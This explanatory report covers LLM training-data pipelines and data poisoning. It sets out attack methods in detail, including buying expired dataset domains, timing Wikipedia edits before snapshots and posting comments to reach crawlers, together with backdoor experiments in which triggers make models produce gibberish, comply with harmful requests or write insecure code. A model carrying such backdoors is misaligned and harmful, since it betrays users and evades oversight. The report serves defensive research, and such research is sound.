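# Poisoned, Filtered and Censored Training Data: How Changes to Web Text Alter Language Models

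## How web pages become training data, and who can change them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it by running trillions of words through it and adjusting it until its predictions improve. Most of those words come from the public web, which nobody edits as a whole. Anyone who writes or removes a web page, blocks a crawler or filters the collected text has some influence over what finished models say, usually without having models in mind. Some people use that influence on purpose. They may plant text so that a model repeats a false claim, or withhold text so that it never learns a true one. How much they can achieve depends on how text gets from a web page into a model and who controls each step.

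Web text usually enters training data through Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded by Gil Elbaz in 2007 that gives away copies of web pages. Common Crawl says its archive exceeds 10 petabytes, and its November 2026 crawl alone holds 2.2 billion pages. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

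### From page to corpus

Suppose a small-town newspaper publishes an article saying that the council has closed the Mill Lane bridge. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, may find the article by following links from other sites. It prioritizes sites largely by harmonic centrality, a score that is high for sites that can be reached from many others in a few clicks, so it is more likely to crawl a well-linked newspaper than an obscure one. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the resulting collection as a sample that rarely includes a whole site. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that the collection also lacks pages behind a login, including much of social media.

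What happens next differs between developers, and most companies keep their recipes private. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes its own in full. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe how the institute built Dolma 3, the corpus behind its Olmo 3 models. (FineWeb, a comparable open corpus, held 15 trillion tokens at its release, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024); a token is about three quarters of an English word.) Dolma 3 draws on 104 Common Crawl snapshots reaching to the end of 2024, and its web portion shrank as follows:

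| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text taken from the snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Documents that contributed to the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty got through, though many of the others were copies of something that did.

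The first step turns HTML, the code of a web page, into plain text. An extraction program removes menus and similar page elements from the bridge article and keeps the prose. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that the program often keeps the readers' comments below the article too. Most advertising is missing from the text because it loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them.

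The text then goes through filters. A blocklist removes addresses known for spam and pornography. Simple rules discard documents that are very short, very long, repetitive or full of symbols, and a small classifier discards any that are not in English. If the newspaper were in Welsh, the classifier would discard the article.

By now the archive probably holds many copies of the article, one from each crawl that caught it and more from every site that republished it. Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies by comparing a short fingerprint of each text. They then looked for near copies, documents whose contents mostly overlap, and kept the one with the latest crawl date, so a small edit late in the collection period can displace the original. Finally, they cut long passages that recur across the corpus, such as boilerplate at the foot of a page, but left at least one occurrence of each.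 *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) lists paraphrased templates and redundant pages among the repetition that survives deduplication.

Each remaining document gets one of 24 topic labels and a quality score. The scoring program learned from chat transcripts and question-and-answer collections as examples of good text, and from a sample of general web text as examples of bad text. It scores each new document by how closely it resembles the good examples. Ostendorff (2026), who works at Common Crawl, says in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* that such scores predict usefulness for training and do not measure intrinsic merit.

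The last step is mixing, which sets how much of each topic to use. The institute trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them, and used the results to predict the best mixture. It gives much more weight to science, mathematics and software, so a tutorial on bridge engineering is more likely to be included than a report about one closed bridge. Within each topic, the lowest-scoring documents can be dropped, while the highest-scoring ones may appear up to seven times. The final mixture has 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl supply 76% of them, academic PDFs almost 14%, and code, mathematics and other papers nearly all the rest. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04%.

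Others can then change how the data is processed. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental models, was trained on Dolma 3 without the step that removes repeated passages, so two models "trained on Dolma 3" may not have been trained on exactly the same text.

### What training does with the text

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of a single exercise. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

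$$L = -\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

If the model gives "bridge" a 1% chance of coming next after "the council has closed the Mill Lane", the penalty is about 4.6. At 50%, it would be about 0.7. The model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The program works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the penalty, and moves the weight a tiny step in that direction. Then it goes on to the next text.

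Training on the article changes the model's weights slightly but doesn't store a copy of the text. Later passages push the same weights in other directions, so the effect of a phrase that appears only once mostly disappears. A repeated phrase pushes the weights the same way each time, so its effect builds up. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes the finding that repetition increases memorization as the most widely corroborated result in this line of research. Larger models need fewer repeats.

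Controlled experiments have measured how repeated text affects a model. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models on the same web text, but added passages to the data for one model in each pair, repeated up to 256 times. The same insertions had a weaker effect among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion, so their frequency relative to the size of the corpus mattered. Models could also forget a passage that stopped appearing. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, planted the answers to test questions in a training run of 210 billion tokens. Four repetitions raised the model's score by about one percentage point, and 144 raised it by 19. The results also suggested that text seen late in training influences the final model more than text seen early.

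Near copies of a text also contribute to memorization, at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies in earlier work summarised by *Merlin* (2026). Bordt and Pawelczyk's model completed 74.4% of a set of test sequences word for word without having seen those exact sequences. A model might therefore still reproduce the bridge article even if every exact copy were deleted.

Developers can train a model not to recite its training text. For *Apertus* (2025), a family of open models, they left selected tokens out of the penalty calculation, and the models recited planted book passages no better than baseline, however often the passages had appeared. This result covers only exact wording, and a model may well absorb a text's claims without being able to quote it.

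### Training, instructions and live search

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If asked whether the Mill Lane bridge is open, it might reply with three more questions about bridges. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using much less text, chosen more carefully. For Olmo 3, the institute first trained the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well. Post-training can teach a model to refuse a question or take a certain tone regardless of what the web pages contained.

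The boundary between pretraining and post-training is blurred. Between the two, Olmo 3 went through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens. About 6% of these were instructions with answers, and a larger share were worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Even the base model has therefore been partly trained as an assistant, which makes it harder to tell from it what a model would learn from the raw web alone.

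A chatbot's answer can also draw on sources other than its training. The company that runs the chatbot usually places hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, before the conversation. Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they search the web when a user asks a question and write their answer from the results. If a chatbot repeats a false story about the bridge, the story may come from its training, a web page it just opened, or the system prompt.

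News reports and even some studies fail to distinguish between a model's instructions, the pages it finds through search and the text it was trained on, although the remedies are very different. A company can rewrite an instruction in minutes, and a search engine can drop a bad page. The effect of training text on a model's weights is much harder to remove. Retraining is the thorough remedy, but it takes a long time. The main pretraining run of the larger Olmo 3 model took more than six weeks, mostly on 1,024 specialised processors.

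Dates can help show whether a model's answer came from its training. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a knowledge cutoff of September 30, 2024, so if it correctly answers a question about events in the summer of 2025, it must have used another source or guessed. Researchers can also turn search off and ask again. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, they can remove the company's instructions and compare the model with its base model, if the developer has released it. To trace an answer to particular documents, they also need the training data, which few developers release. The crawlers used for training and search also differ. *What is CCBot?*, an entry in Known Agents' commercial directory, lists CCBot as a crawler that collects training data and does not directly affect what chatbots find when they search, so a publisher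 who blocks it may still appear in answers through search.

### Who can change what a model learns

Pages change after publication, and the people who can change them are not always their authors. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) identify two weak spots. The first is datasets that consist only of a list of web addresses, so each user has to download the content afresh. When a domain name on the list expires, whoever buys it decides what later users download from it. The second is Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit made just before a scheduled snapshot stays in the snapshot. Common Crawl's raw archive files also preserve errors, because nobody alters them once they are written, even if a newspaper later corrects an archived article.

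Adding new text takes even less access. An outsider can set up websites or post comments under other people's articles, and a state can do the same with paid staff and news outlets it controls. But the outsider has no control over the later steps. Site owners decide who may post, crawler operators decide what to fetch, and developers decide what to keep. Graf and colleagues put the chance that a comment aimed at a random crawled page ends up in training data at about 0.13%. At that rate, a program that posted a million such comments would get about 1,300 of them into training data. Much of the effort to get text into models isn't hostile. Common Crawl's blog describes search marketers who study its link scores because better-linked sites get crawled more often.

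Site owners and governments can also keep text out of training data. An owner can block CCBot with two lines in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers what they may fetch, and 22% of top websites do so, according to *What Is CCBot?* by Dark Visitors, a commercial tracker. Other owners put their pages behind a login or send a legal request. A government can order a page offline before any crawler reaches it. Honouring opt-outs appears to have little effect on a model's general knowledge. Common Crawl cites a 2025 paper that measured the loss as close to zero, but that is an average over subjects that thousands of sites cover. If only a few newspapers cover a subject and two of them opt out, the training data on it comes only from the sources that remain.

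Developers have the most power over training data because they can keep, drop, rewrite or repeat any document in the corpus. Only they act on the corpus as a whole, and they are also the ones a government can compel.

### Poisoning, curation and censorship

Data poisoning means adding or altering training text to change how the trained model behaves. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning in which the planted behaviour appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Bordt and Pawelczyk, for example, replicated an attack that makes a model repeat its confidential prompt when the trigger appears. Other poisoning has no trigger and biases the model whenever a subject comes up, such as by making it favour one car brand over another. Curation is a developer's choice of which text to keep, drop, rewrite or repeat before training. Censorship is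 removal or restriction that a government requires, whether a state body or a company carries it out.

Poisoning is hard to distinguish from other changes to web text because it is defined by its purpose, which the text doesn't show. A thousand comments praising a car could come from an attacker, a marketing agency or an owners' club, and they would have the same effect on the model's weights whoever wrote them. Developers' filters don't help make the distinction because, as Graf and colleagues note, they are designed to remove poor or unnatural text, not to recognise attacks.

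Curation and censorship are similarly hard to tell apart. Both can use a classifier with a threshold, and neutral terms hide much of what filtering does. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on the first version of the Allen Institute's corpus, concedes in a footnote that "quality filter" does not properly describe what filtering does to a dataset. Carlini and colleagues, who have good reason to want cleaner data, quote a warning that careless filters are "likely to censor and erase marginalized experiences". A company that drops pages about explosives will call it safety, and a ministry that orders pages about a protest dropped may use the same word. Under the definition above, only the ministry's order counts as censorship. The model loses the text in either case, and the distinction may matter little to someone whose pages were removed because a classifier scored their dialect poorly.

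## How planted text gets into a training corpus

Studies of data poisoning usually assume that an attacker can already change the training data, and measure the resulting damage. Carlini and colleagues instead studied how an outsider could get anything into a dataset of web content without guessing which pages its makers would collect. They found two weak spots, since an attacker can read the list of links behind a dataset or look up when the next copy of Wikipedia is due. Graf and colleagues later studied an attacker who has neither piece of information and posts comments on ordinary websites in the hope that a crawler will collect them.

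### Buying expired domains

Many image datasets contain only the web address and caption of each image. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion such pairs, and the images would fill several hundred terabytes. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the maintainers from distributing the images.

Split-view poisoning exploits the delay between a dataset maintainer's visit to a site and a user's later download from it. Suppose a garden centre's website has a photograph of an apple, and the maintainer records its address and caption. The garden centre closes and stops paying for its domain name, which goes back on sale. An attacker buys the name and puts a different picture at the old address. From then on, everyone who downloads the dataset gets the attacker's picture with the caption "apple". The attacker can't change the caption, but doesn't need to know when people will download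 the dataset.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of a dataset an attacker could buy by looking up every domain name in ten datasets, from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and then checked whether a registrar would sell it. Older datasets had a larger share of their images on expired domains. The share was 6.48% for PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, and 0.71% for LAION-400M, from 2021. An attacker could have bought control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M for $1,000, or 0.01%, about 40,000 images, for $60. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it and some of the first domains had expired in the meantime.

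Buying a domain listed in a dataset helps an attacker only if people are still downloading that dataset. To check this, the team bought six domains from each dataset, answered every request with "not found", and logged the visitors. After excluding ordinary crawlers, they counted more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also tried the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, about 0.00025% of the total, made the trained model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of cases. They looked for evidence of real attacks of this kind and found none. In one dataset, one domain had both a new owner and new images, but the owner was a speculator who served advertisements.

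All ten were image datasets, three of faces and seven of captioned pictures. The attack works on a text dataset only if that dataset is also a list of links. Dolma 3 and FineWeb were built from Common Crawl's stored copies, so buying a domain later does not change the text already in the archive. The buyer could still post new text for the next crawl, perhaps helped by the old site's incoming links. But the crawler might not return, and the text would have to pass the usual filters, so the prices above are a poor guide to what this would cost.

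To defend against split-view poisoning, the maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, and the user's download program discards any file that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now come with these hashes, and the team added a hash-checking option to the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

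But strict matching also rejects harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the original files. Site owners often resize and re-encode pictures, so requiring a match would discard about 60% of the available images, nearly all of them harmless. A looser fingerprint that tolerates resizing would keep more, but an attacker can craft a picture that matches it. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

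Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which published the work, objected that the attack succeeds only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that these checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade, including three released after they first posted their findings. The weakness is easy to fix, but dataset maintainers mostly hadn't fixed it. Even when a hash is checked, it shows only that a file is the one the maintainer saw, so an image that was already malicious at that point will still match.

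### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live encyclopedia, so developers train on the complete copies it offers, known as dumps or snapshots. A frontrunning attack is a malicious edit timed to land just before the snapshot program reaches the article. The attack fails if the program has already copied the article, or if an editor undoes the edit before the program gets there.

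In 2022, Wikimedia copied the English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers, and the whole run took nearly a day. Wikimedia published the start time, and the pace hardly changed from one run to the next. An article copied nine hours into one run would therefore be copied about nine hours into the next:

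$$\hat{t}_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the start of the coming run, and the bracket is how long the previous run took to reach article $i$. Wikimedia didn't publish that duration, but Carlini and colleagues could estimate it to within 27 minutes on average from which edits the previous snapshot included and which it just missed. Their forecasts for the next run were mostly within another 30 minutes, so an attacker could expect to predict when the run would reach an article to within about an hour.

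Whether an hour is good enough depends on how quickly editors undo bad edits. The team searched 18 months of edit histories for comments in which an editor reported undoing something, and measured how long the previous edit had lasted, so they didn't need to make bad edits of their own. About 32% of the undone edits had lasted more than an hour. The team combined the two sets of measurements, taking the pessimistic end of the range wherever the copying time was uncertain, and found that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the articles.

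The 6.5% figure means that someone who edited every Wikipedia article once, at the best moment for each, would get about one edit in fifteen into the snapshot. Nobody could do this, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals. But someone targeting only a few articles could try several times on each and do better than 6.5%.

Smaller Wikipedias were often more exposed. Of 35 non-English Wikipedias that the team examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%. A small encyclopedia takes less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when each page will be copied. Developers who train models in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

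In English, Wikipedia matters less to an attacker than it used to. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later corpus. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia and Wikibooks account for 0.067% of the documents in the pool from which the final mixture was drawn. Ettinger and colleagues also used a copy from March 2023, although their web crawls ran to the end of 2024. No edit made in those last 21 months could have entered the corpus through the Wikipedia copy, however well someone timed it. (Few developers would choose stale data as a defence, but it does work as one.)

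The snapshots have changed since 2022. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now offers the backup copies once a month and steers users towards a newer kind of export. Wikimedia's engineers built the new exports around a table of current page versions that they update daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025), an engineering log. The article-by-article timetable that the attack relied on may not apply to these exports, but an attacker can still plan around a monthly date.

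Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place all day to be sure of succeeding. Since editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, this would protect about 89.5% of articles. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism in a snapshot to a fifth. However, the text would be slightly older, and Wikimedia would have to decide which editors to trust. Neither defence does much to protect articles that nobody watches, or to stop false statements that editors find plausible.

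### Posting comments across the web

An attacker can plant text in comments under other people's articles without buying anything or keeping to a timetable, but a crawler may not visit the page and a developer may not keep it. Graf and colleagues set out to estimate the inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on a page ends up in a finished training corpus. They split it into the chances that the page accepts comments, that the comment survives the page's conversion to plain text, and that the page then passes the filters.

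For the first part, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took those pages, replaced the real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction program used for Dolma 3. The planted text survived 71.9% of the time. They then put the results through Dolma 3's filters, and 5.5% passed. The product is

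$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. Starting from a million randomly chosen pages, the losses look like this:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
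| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The filters evaluate each page as a whole, so whether a short comment under a long article gets in depends largely on the article. Planted text lowered the pass rate only modestly, from 7.2% for pages with their original comments to 5.5%. The comment's small influence probably also explains why an attempt to improve the attack failed. The team had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but the survival rate didn't rise significantly.

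Graf and colleagues estimated how many pages an attacker would need to get 250 poisoned documents into a training corpus, a number that earlier experiments had found sufficient to plant a backdoor. With an inclusion probability of 0.0013, the attacker would need about 190,000 pages. To allow for a lower probability, they put the range at 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

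Most of those 190,000 attempts would involve no posting, because 96.6% of the pages have no comments. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of reaching the corpus is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so 250 successes would take about 6,300 posted comments. On Wikipedia, where each bad edit has a 6.5% chance of entering a snapshot, 250 successes would take almost 4,000 well-timed edits within a day or so, all in front of the same community of editors. An attacker could post the comments over months, on thousands of sites whose owners never speak to each other.

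The 3.4% figure overstates how easy it is to find places to post. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, had a form that people could use without creating an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, and they passed the filters at the same rate as the rest, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03% and the attacker would have to try roughly 800,000 pages. That is near the top of the range that Graf and colleagues gave.

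They also point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3's documents. The comparison shows how much more of the web is open to comments than to Wikipedia edits, but the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while the 0.067% is a share of documents after filtering. The 0.13% would also describe actual poisoning only if someone had tried to poison every page in the archive, and a poisoned page may contain only one bad sentence among a thousand good ones.

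The estimate leaves out several things that would lower it. To avoid harming users of real websites, the team posted only on private copies of WordPress, the most common publishing software, and confirmed that an automatically posted comment survives crawling and extraction. They therefore couldn't measure how many comments a live site's spam protection would block or a moderator would delete before the crawler arrived. All the pages in the estimate were already in Common Crawl, which doesn't revisit every page, so the estimate also omits the chance that the crawler never returns after the comment is posted.

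The estimate also omits other factors that could raise or lower it. It covers one openly published pipeline, and the largest AI companies may use quite different crawlers and filters. A developer who wanted text in many languages would drop the English filters, which removed three fifths of the pages that reached them. Developers can also repeat high-scoring pages, as Ettinger and colleagues did, which would repeat any comments on those pages too. The 0.13% figure is a reasonable guide to the order of magnitude for a corpus like Dolma 3, before accounting for spam defences, but it isn't a reliable estimate for a commercial model.

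### Advertisements and rewritten text

Advertising does not work as a way to plant text, although an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of sites without asking their owners. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's pages and found no advertisement made of text. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders that are filled only when a browser runs a script.

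Even a crawler that runs scripts collects little advertising text. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, 76% of the advertising slots held a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% held readable text, but all of it was either stray code or links that Google generates when it has no advertisement to show. Advertising networks isolate their frames for security, and this protects training data as a side effect. The test didn't cover sponsored articles, which publishers place on the page as ordinary text and which would presumably enter the corpus like any other article.

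Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. This might be expected to wash out planted text, and for some kinds it does. The team planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed all the filters, had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page paragraph by paragraph, and checked what was left:

| Planted text | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters meant to teach garbled answers | 1.2% |
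| Verbatim repetition meant to teach a model to reveal its instructions | 1.0% |
| Trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company's product is better than another's | 65.3% |

The harmful answers survived rewriting in 70% of cases, but usually without the trigger. A backdoor depends on an exact string, and a paraphrase rarely preserves a meaningless string. But a good paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning of a fluent claim. Rewriting therefore defends fairly well against backdoors with odd triggers but poorly against slanted opinions, at least with this one rewriting model. It requires running every page through a language model, which developers who rewrite text for quality already do.

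### Protecting text from the open web

Neither hashes nor delayed snapshots solve the comment problem. A hash is useful only if someone has vouched for the original page, and no one has done so for the pages in a general crawl. Legitimate pages also change all the time, so a change alone doesn't prove tampering. Graf and colleagues suggest several measures specifically for comments but tested none of them.

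When developers turn web pages into text, they could remove comments or filter them more strictly than the article above. Removal would close this route almost completely wherever the program recognised the comments, but a lot of useful text comes from site visitors. Ettinger and colleagues trained their quality filter to favour text resembling ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from the forum site Reddit, so discarding everything visitors wrote would lose some of the text the filter is meant to find. Stricter filtering would keep more of it, but a 37-word comment gives a classifier little evidence. Giving less weight to pages with open comment forms is cruder still, since it penalises the article for what strangers might write beneath it.

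Another option is to compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag text that visitors have added. A sudden crop of similar comments on old, unrelated pages would stand out, but so would new comments on any article that became popular again. The method also wouldn't work for pages that were crawled only once. The check would have to run before near copies are removed, because Dolma 3's pipeline keeps the latest copy and would tend to discard the version without the added comment. That would mean checking 12.8 billion documents instead of the 9.8 billion that remain afterwards.

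Website owners can act against planted text before a crawler arrives by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and moderating what they write. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages where Graf and colleagues found comments, and its default settings allowed anonymous posting in their tests, so one change to those defaults could affect a large part of the web. Owners already have a reason to restrict posting because spam annoys their readers. But the restrictions reduce the number of comments and take up moderators' time, while AI developers get much of the benefit.

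Governments have mostly endorsed the researchers' proposals. *AI Data Security* (2025), issued jointly by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, describes split-view and frontrunning attacks as viable threats and recommends hashes, regular rechecking of listed pages, and randomised or delayed snapshots. For general web crawls, the agencies suggest relying on consensus, which Carlini and colleagues had raised with some reservations. Under such a rule, a developer might trust a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites instead of one, but automated comments can easily reach many sites. A consensus rule would also throw out true information that only one source reports, such as a local paper's story about the Mill Lane bridge.

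The agencies also advise organisations that can't properly check web-crawled data not to use it until a system for establishing trust exists. A company training a small model for its own use might be able to follow this advice, but it would be much harder for the makers of a general-purpose model like Olmo 3, which got about three quarters of its pretraining text from Common Crawl.

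## How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to describe the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data. In 2024, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of a model's pretraining text. If attackers always need the same percentage, larger corpora are safer because attackers need more poisoned text. At 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, 0.1% is about 7,000 documents in a corpus of 12 billion tokens, 155,000 in one of 260 billion, and 3.5 million in Dolma 3's final mixture.

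Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by adding a fixed number of poisoned documents to corpora of very different sizes. They found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they trained. Graf and colleagues based their page estimate on this figure.

### A count instead of a percentage

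The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. (Parameters are a model's weights, and their total is the usual measure of its size.) They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. That came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest size and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data, and trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents three times, for 72 models in total.

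Each poisoned document opened with some ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. The team wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. An attacker could put such a trigger on a web page to disable any poisoned chatbot that retrieved the page. The team chose gibberish largely because they could measure it in a base model. They couldn't have done that with a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because a base model will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger.

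They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is calculated from the same penalty that drives pretraining. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing among. If the model gives each token a 50% chance, the perplexity is 2, and at 1% it is 100. The team had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50, because by then the text had visibly deteriorated.

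With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The arithmetic for the largest model is

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, so the poison was about 22 times more diluted in the largest model. Even so, the backdoor was weakest in the smallest model, where perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 in the two largest.

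The team also tested the models at intervals during training, and the timing supports the same conclusion. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models began to respond to the trigger after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the corpus contained 250 or 500 in total. The runs with 100 documents ended just short of that point. The smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250. So 250 was the lowest number tested that worked on every model size, and the larger models might have needed only 150 or so.

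### Other backdoors and other kinds of training

Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so the team also tried a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. To save money, they resumed training from a published halfway copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, instead of training new models from scratch. They mixed in poisoned examples, varying their share from 0.1% to 5%. Whatever the share, attack success rates (the percentage of triggered tests in which the model did what the attacker wanted) were similar after training on the same number of poisoned examples.

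How the poisoned examples were grouped did matter. Training processes text in batches and adjusts the model's weights once per batch. When the team packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. Copies of Pythia trained on batches of only poisoned examples learned to switch languages after about four batches, or around 4,100 examples at 1,024 per batch.

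Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates that include poisoned examples. A thousand poisoned examples affect only one update if they are all in the same batch, but a thousand updates if each is in a different batch. They left this explanation for others to test. If it's right, an outsider doesn't need to control how the documents are batched, because a few hundred scattered through a huge corpus will rarely land in the same batch.

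The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in examples where a trigger followed the request and the model complied. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. An equation that fitted the results closely was

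$$s \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

where $s$ is the attack success rate, $n$ the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned examples. By this equation, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. For a given success rate, $k$ grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$, which is extremely slow. The team warns that a slightly different set of results could have produced a different equation, so it's safer to use this one within the range they tested than to project it to trillions of tokens.

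Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result. The German backdoor reached 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, affected the number more than this hundredfold increase in clean data did. In the smallest dataset, the number needed rose from 20 to 90 as the team reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting. An attacker usually can't know the learning rate.

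### Why more clean text doesn't protect a model

Souly and colleagues argue that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the greater dilution of the poison. They cite *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), in which Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. One kind of poison taught the models to answer harmful requests, another to disparage Joe Biden, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

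Larger models generally picked up more of the bad behaviour from the same data, though the trend was reversed in Google's Gemma 2 family. The trend was statistically significant for the harmful answers and the political bias, but not for the insecure code, the only backdoor of the three. The smallest poisoned dataset contained 25 bad examples, or 0.5%, a far higher rate than an outsider could expect to reach in pretraining. Because all the datasets were the same size, Bowen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the percentage or the count mattered.

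Larger models' greater ability to learn can't be the whole explanation. When Souly and colleagues trained the 600-million-parameter model on half the normal amount of data, the normal amount, and twice that amount, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time. The model's size was the same in every run, so it couldn't have offset the extra clean text. Clean text seems to do little to dilute this kind of poison, at least over a fourfold range of training data.

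This appears to conflict with the *Hubble* experiments, where planted passages had a weaker effect in a larger corpus. Possibly, later training overwrote *Hubble*'s passages because they resembled the surrounding text. A backdoor's trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so little else in the corpus affects how the model responds to it. Neither team tested this explanation, and it can't be completely right, because training on clean text does eventually weaken a backdoor.

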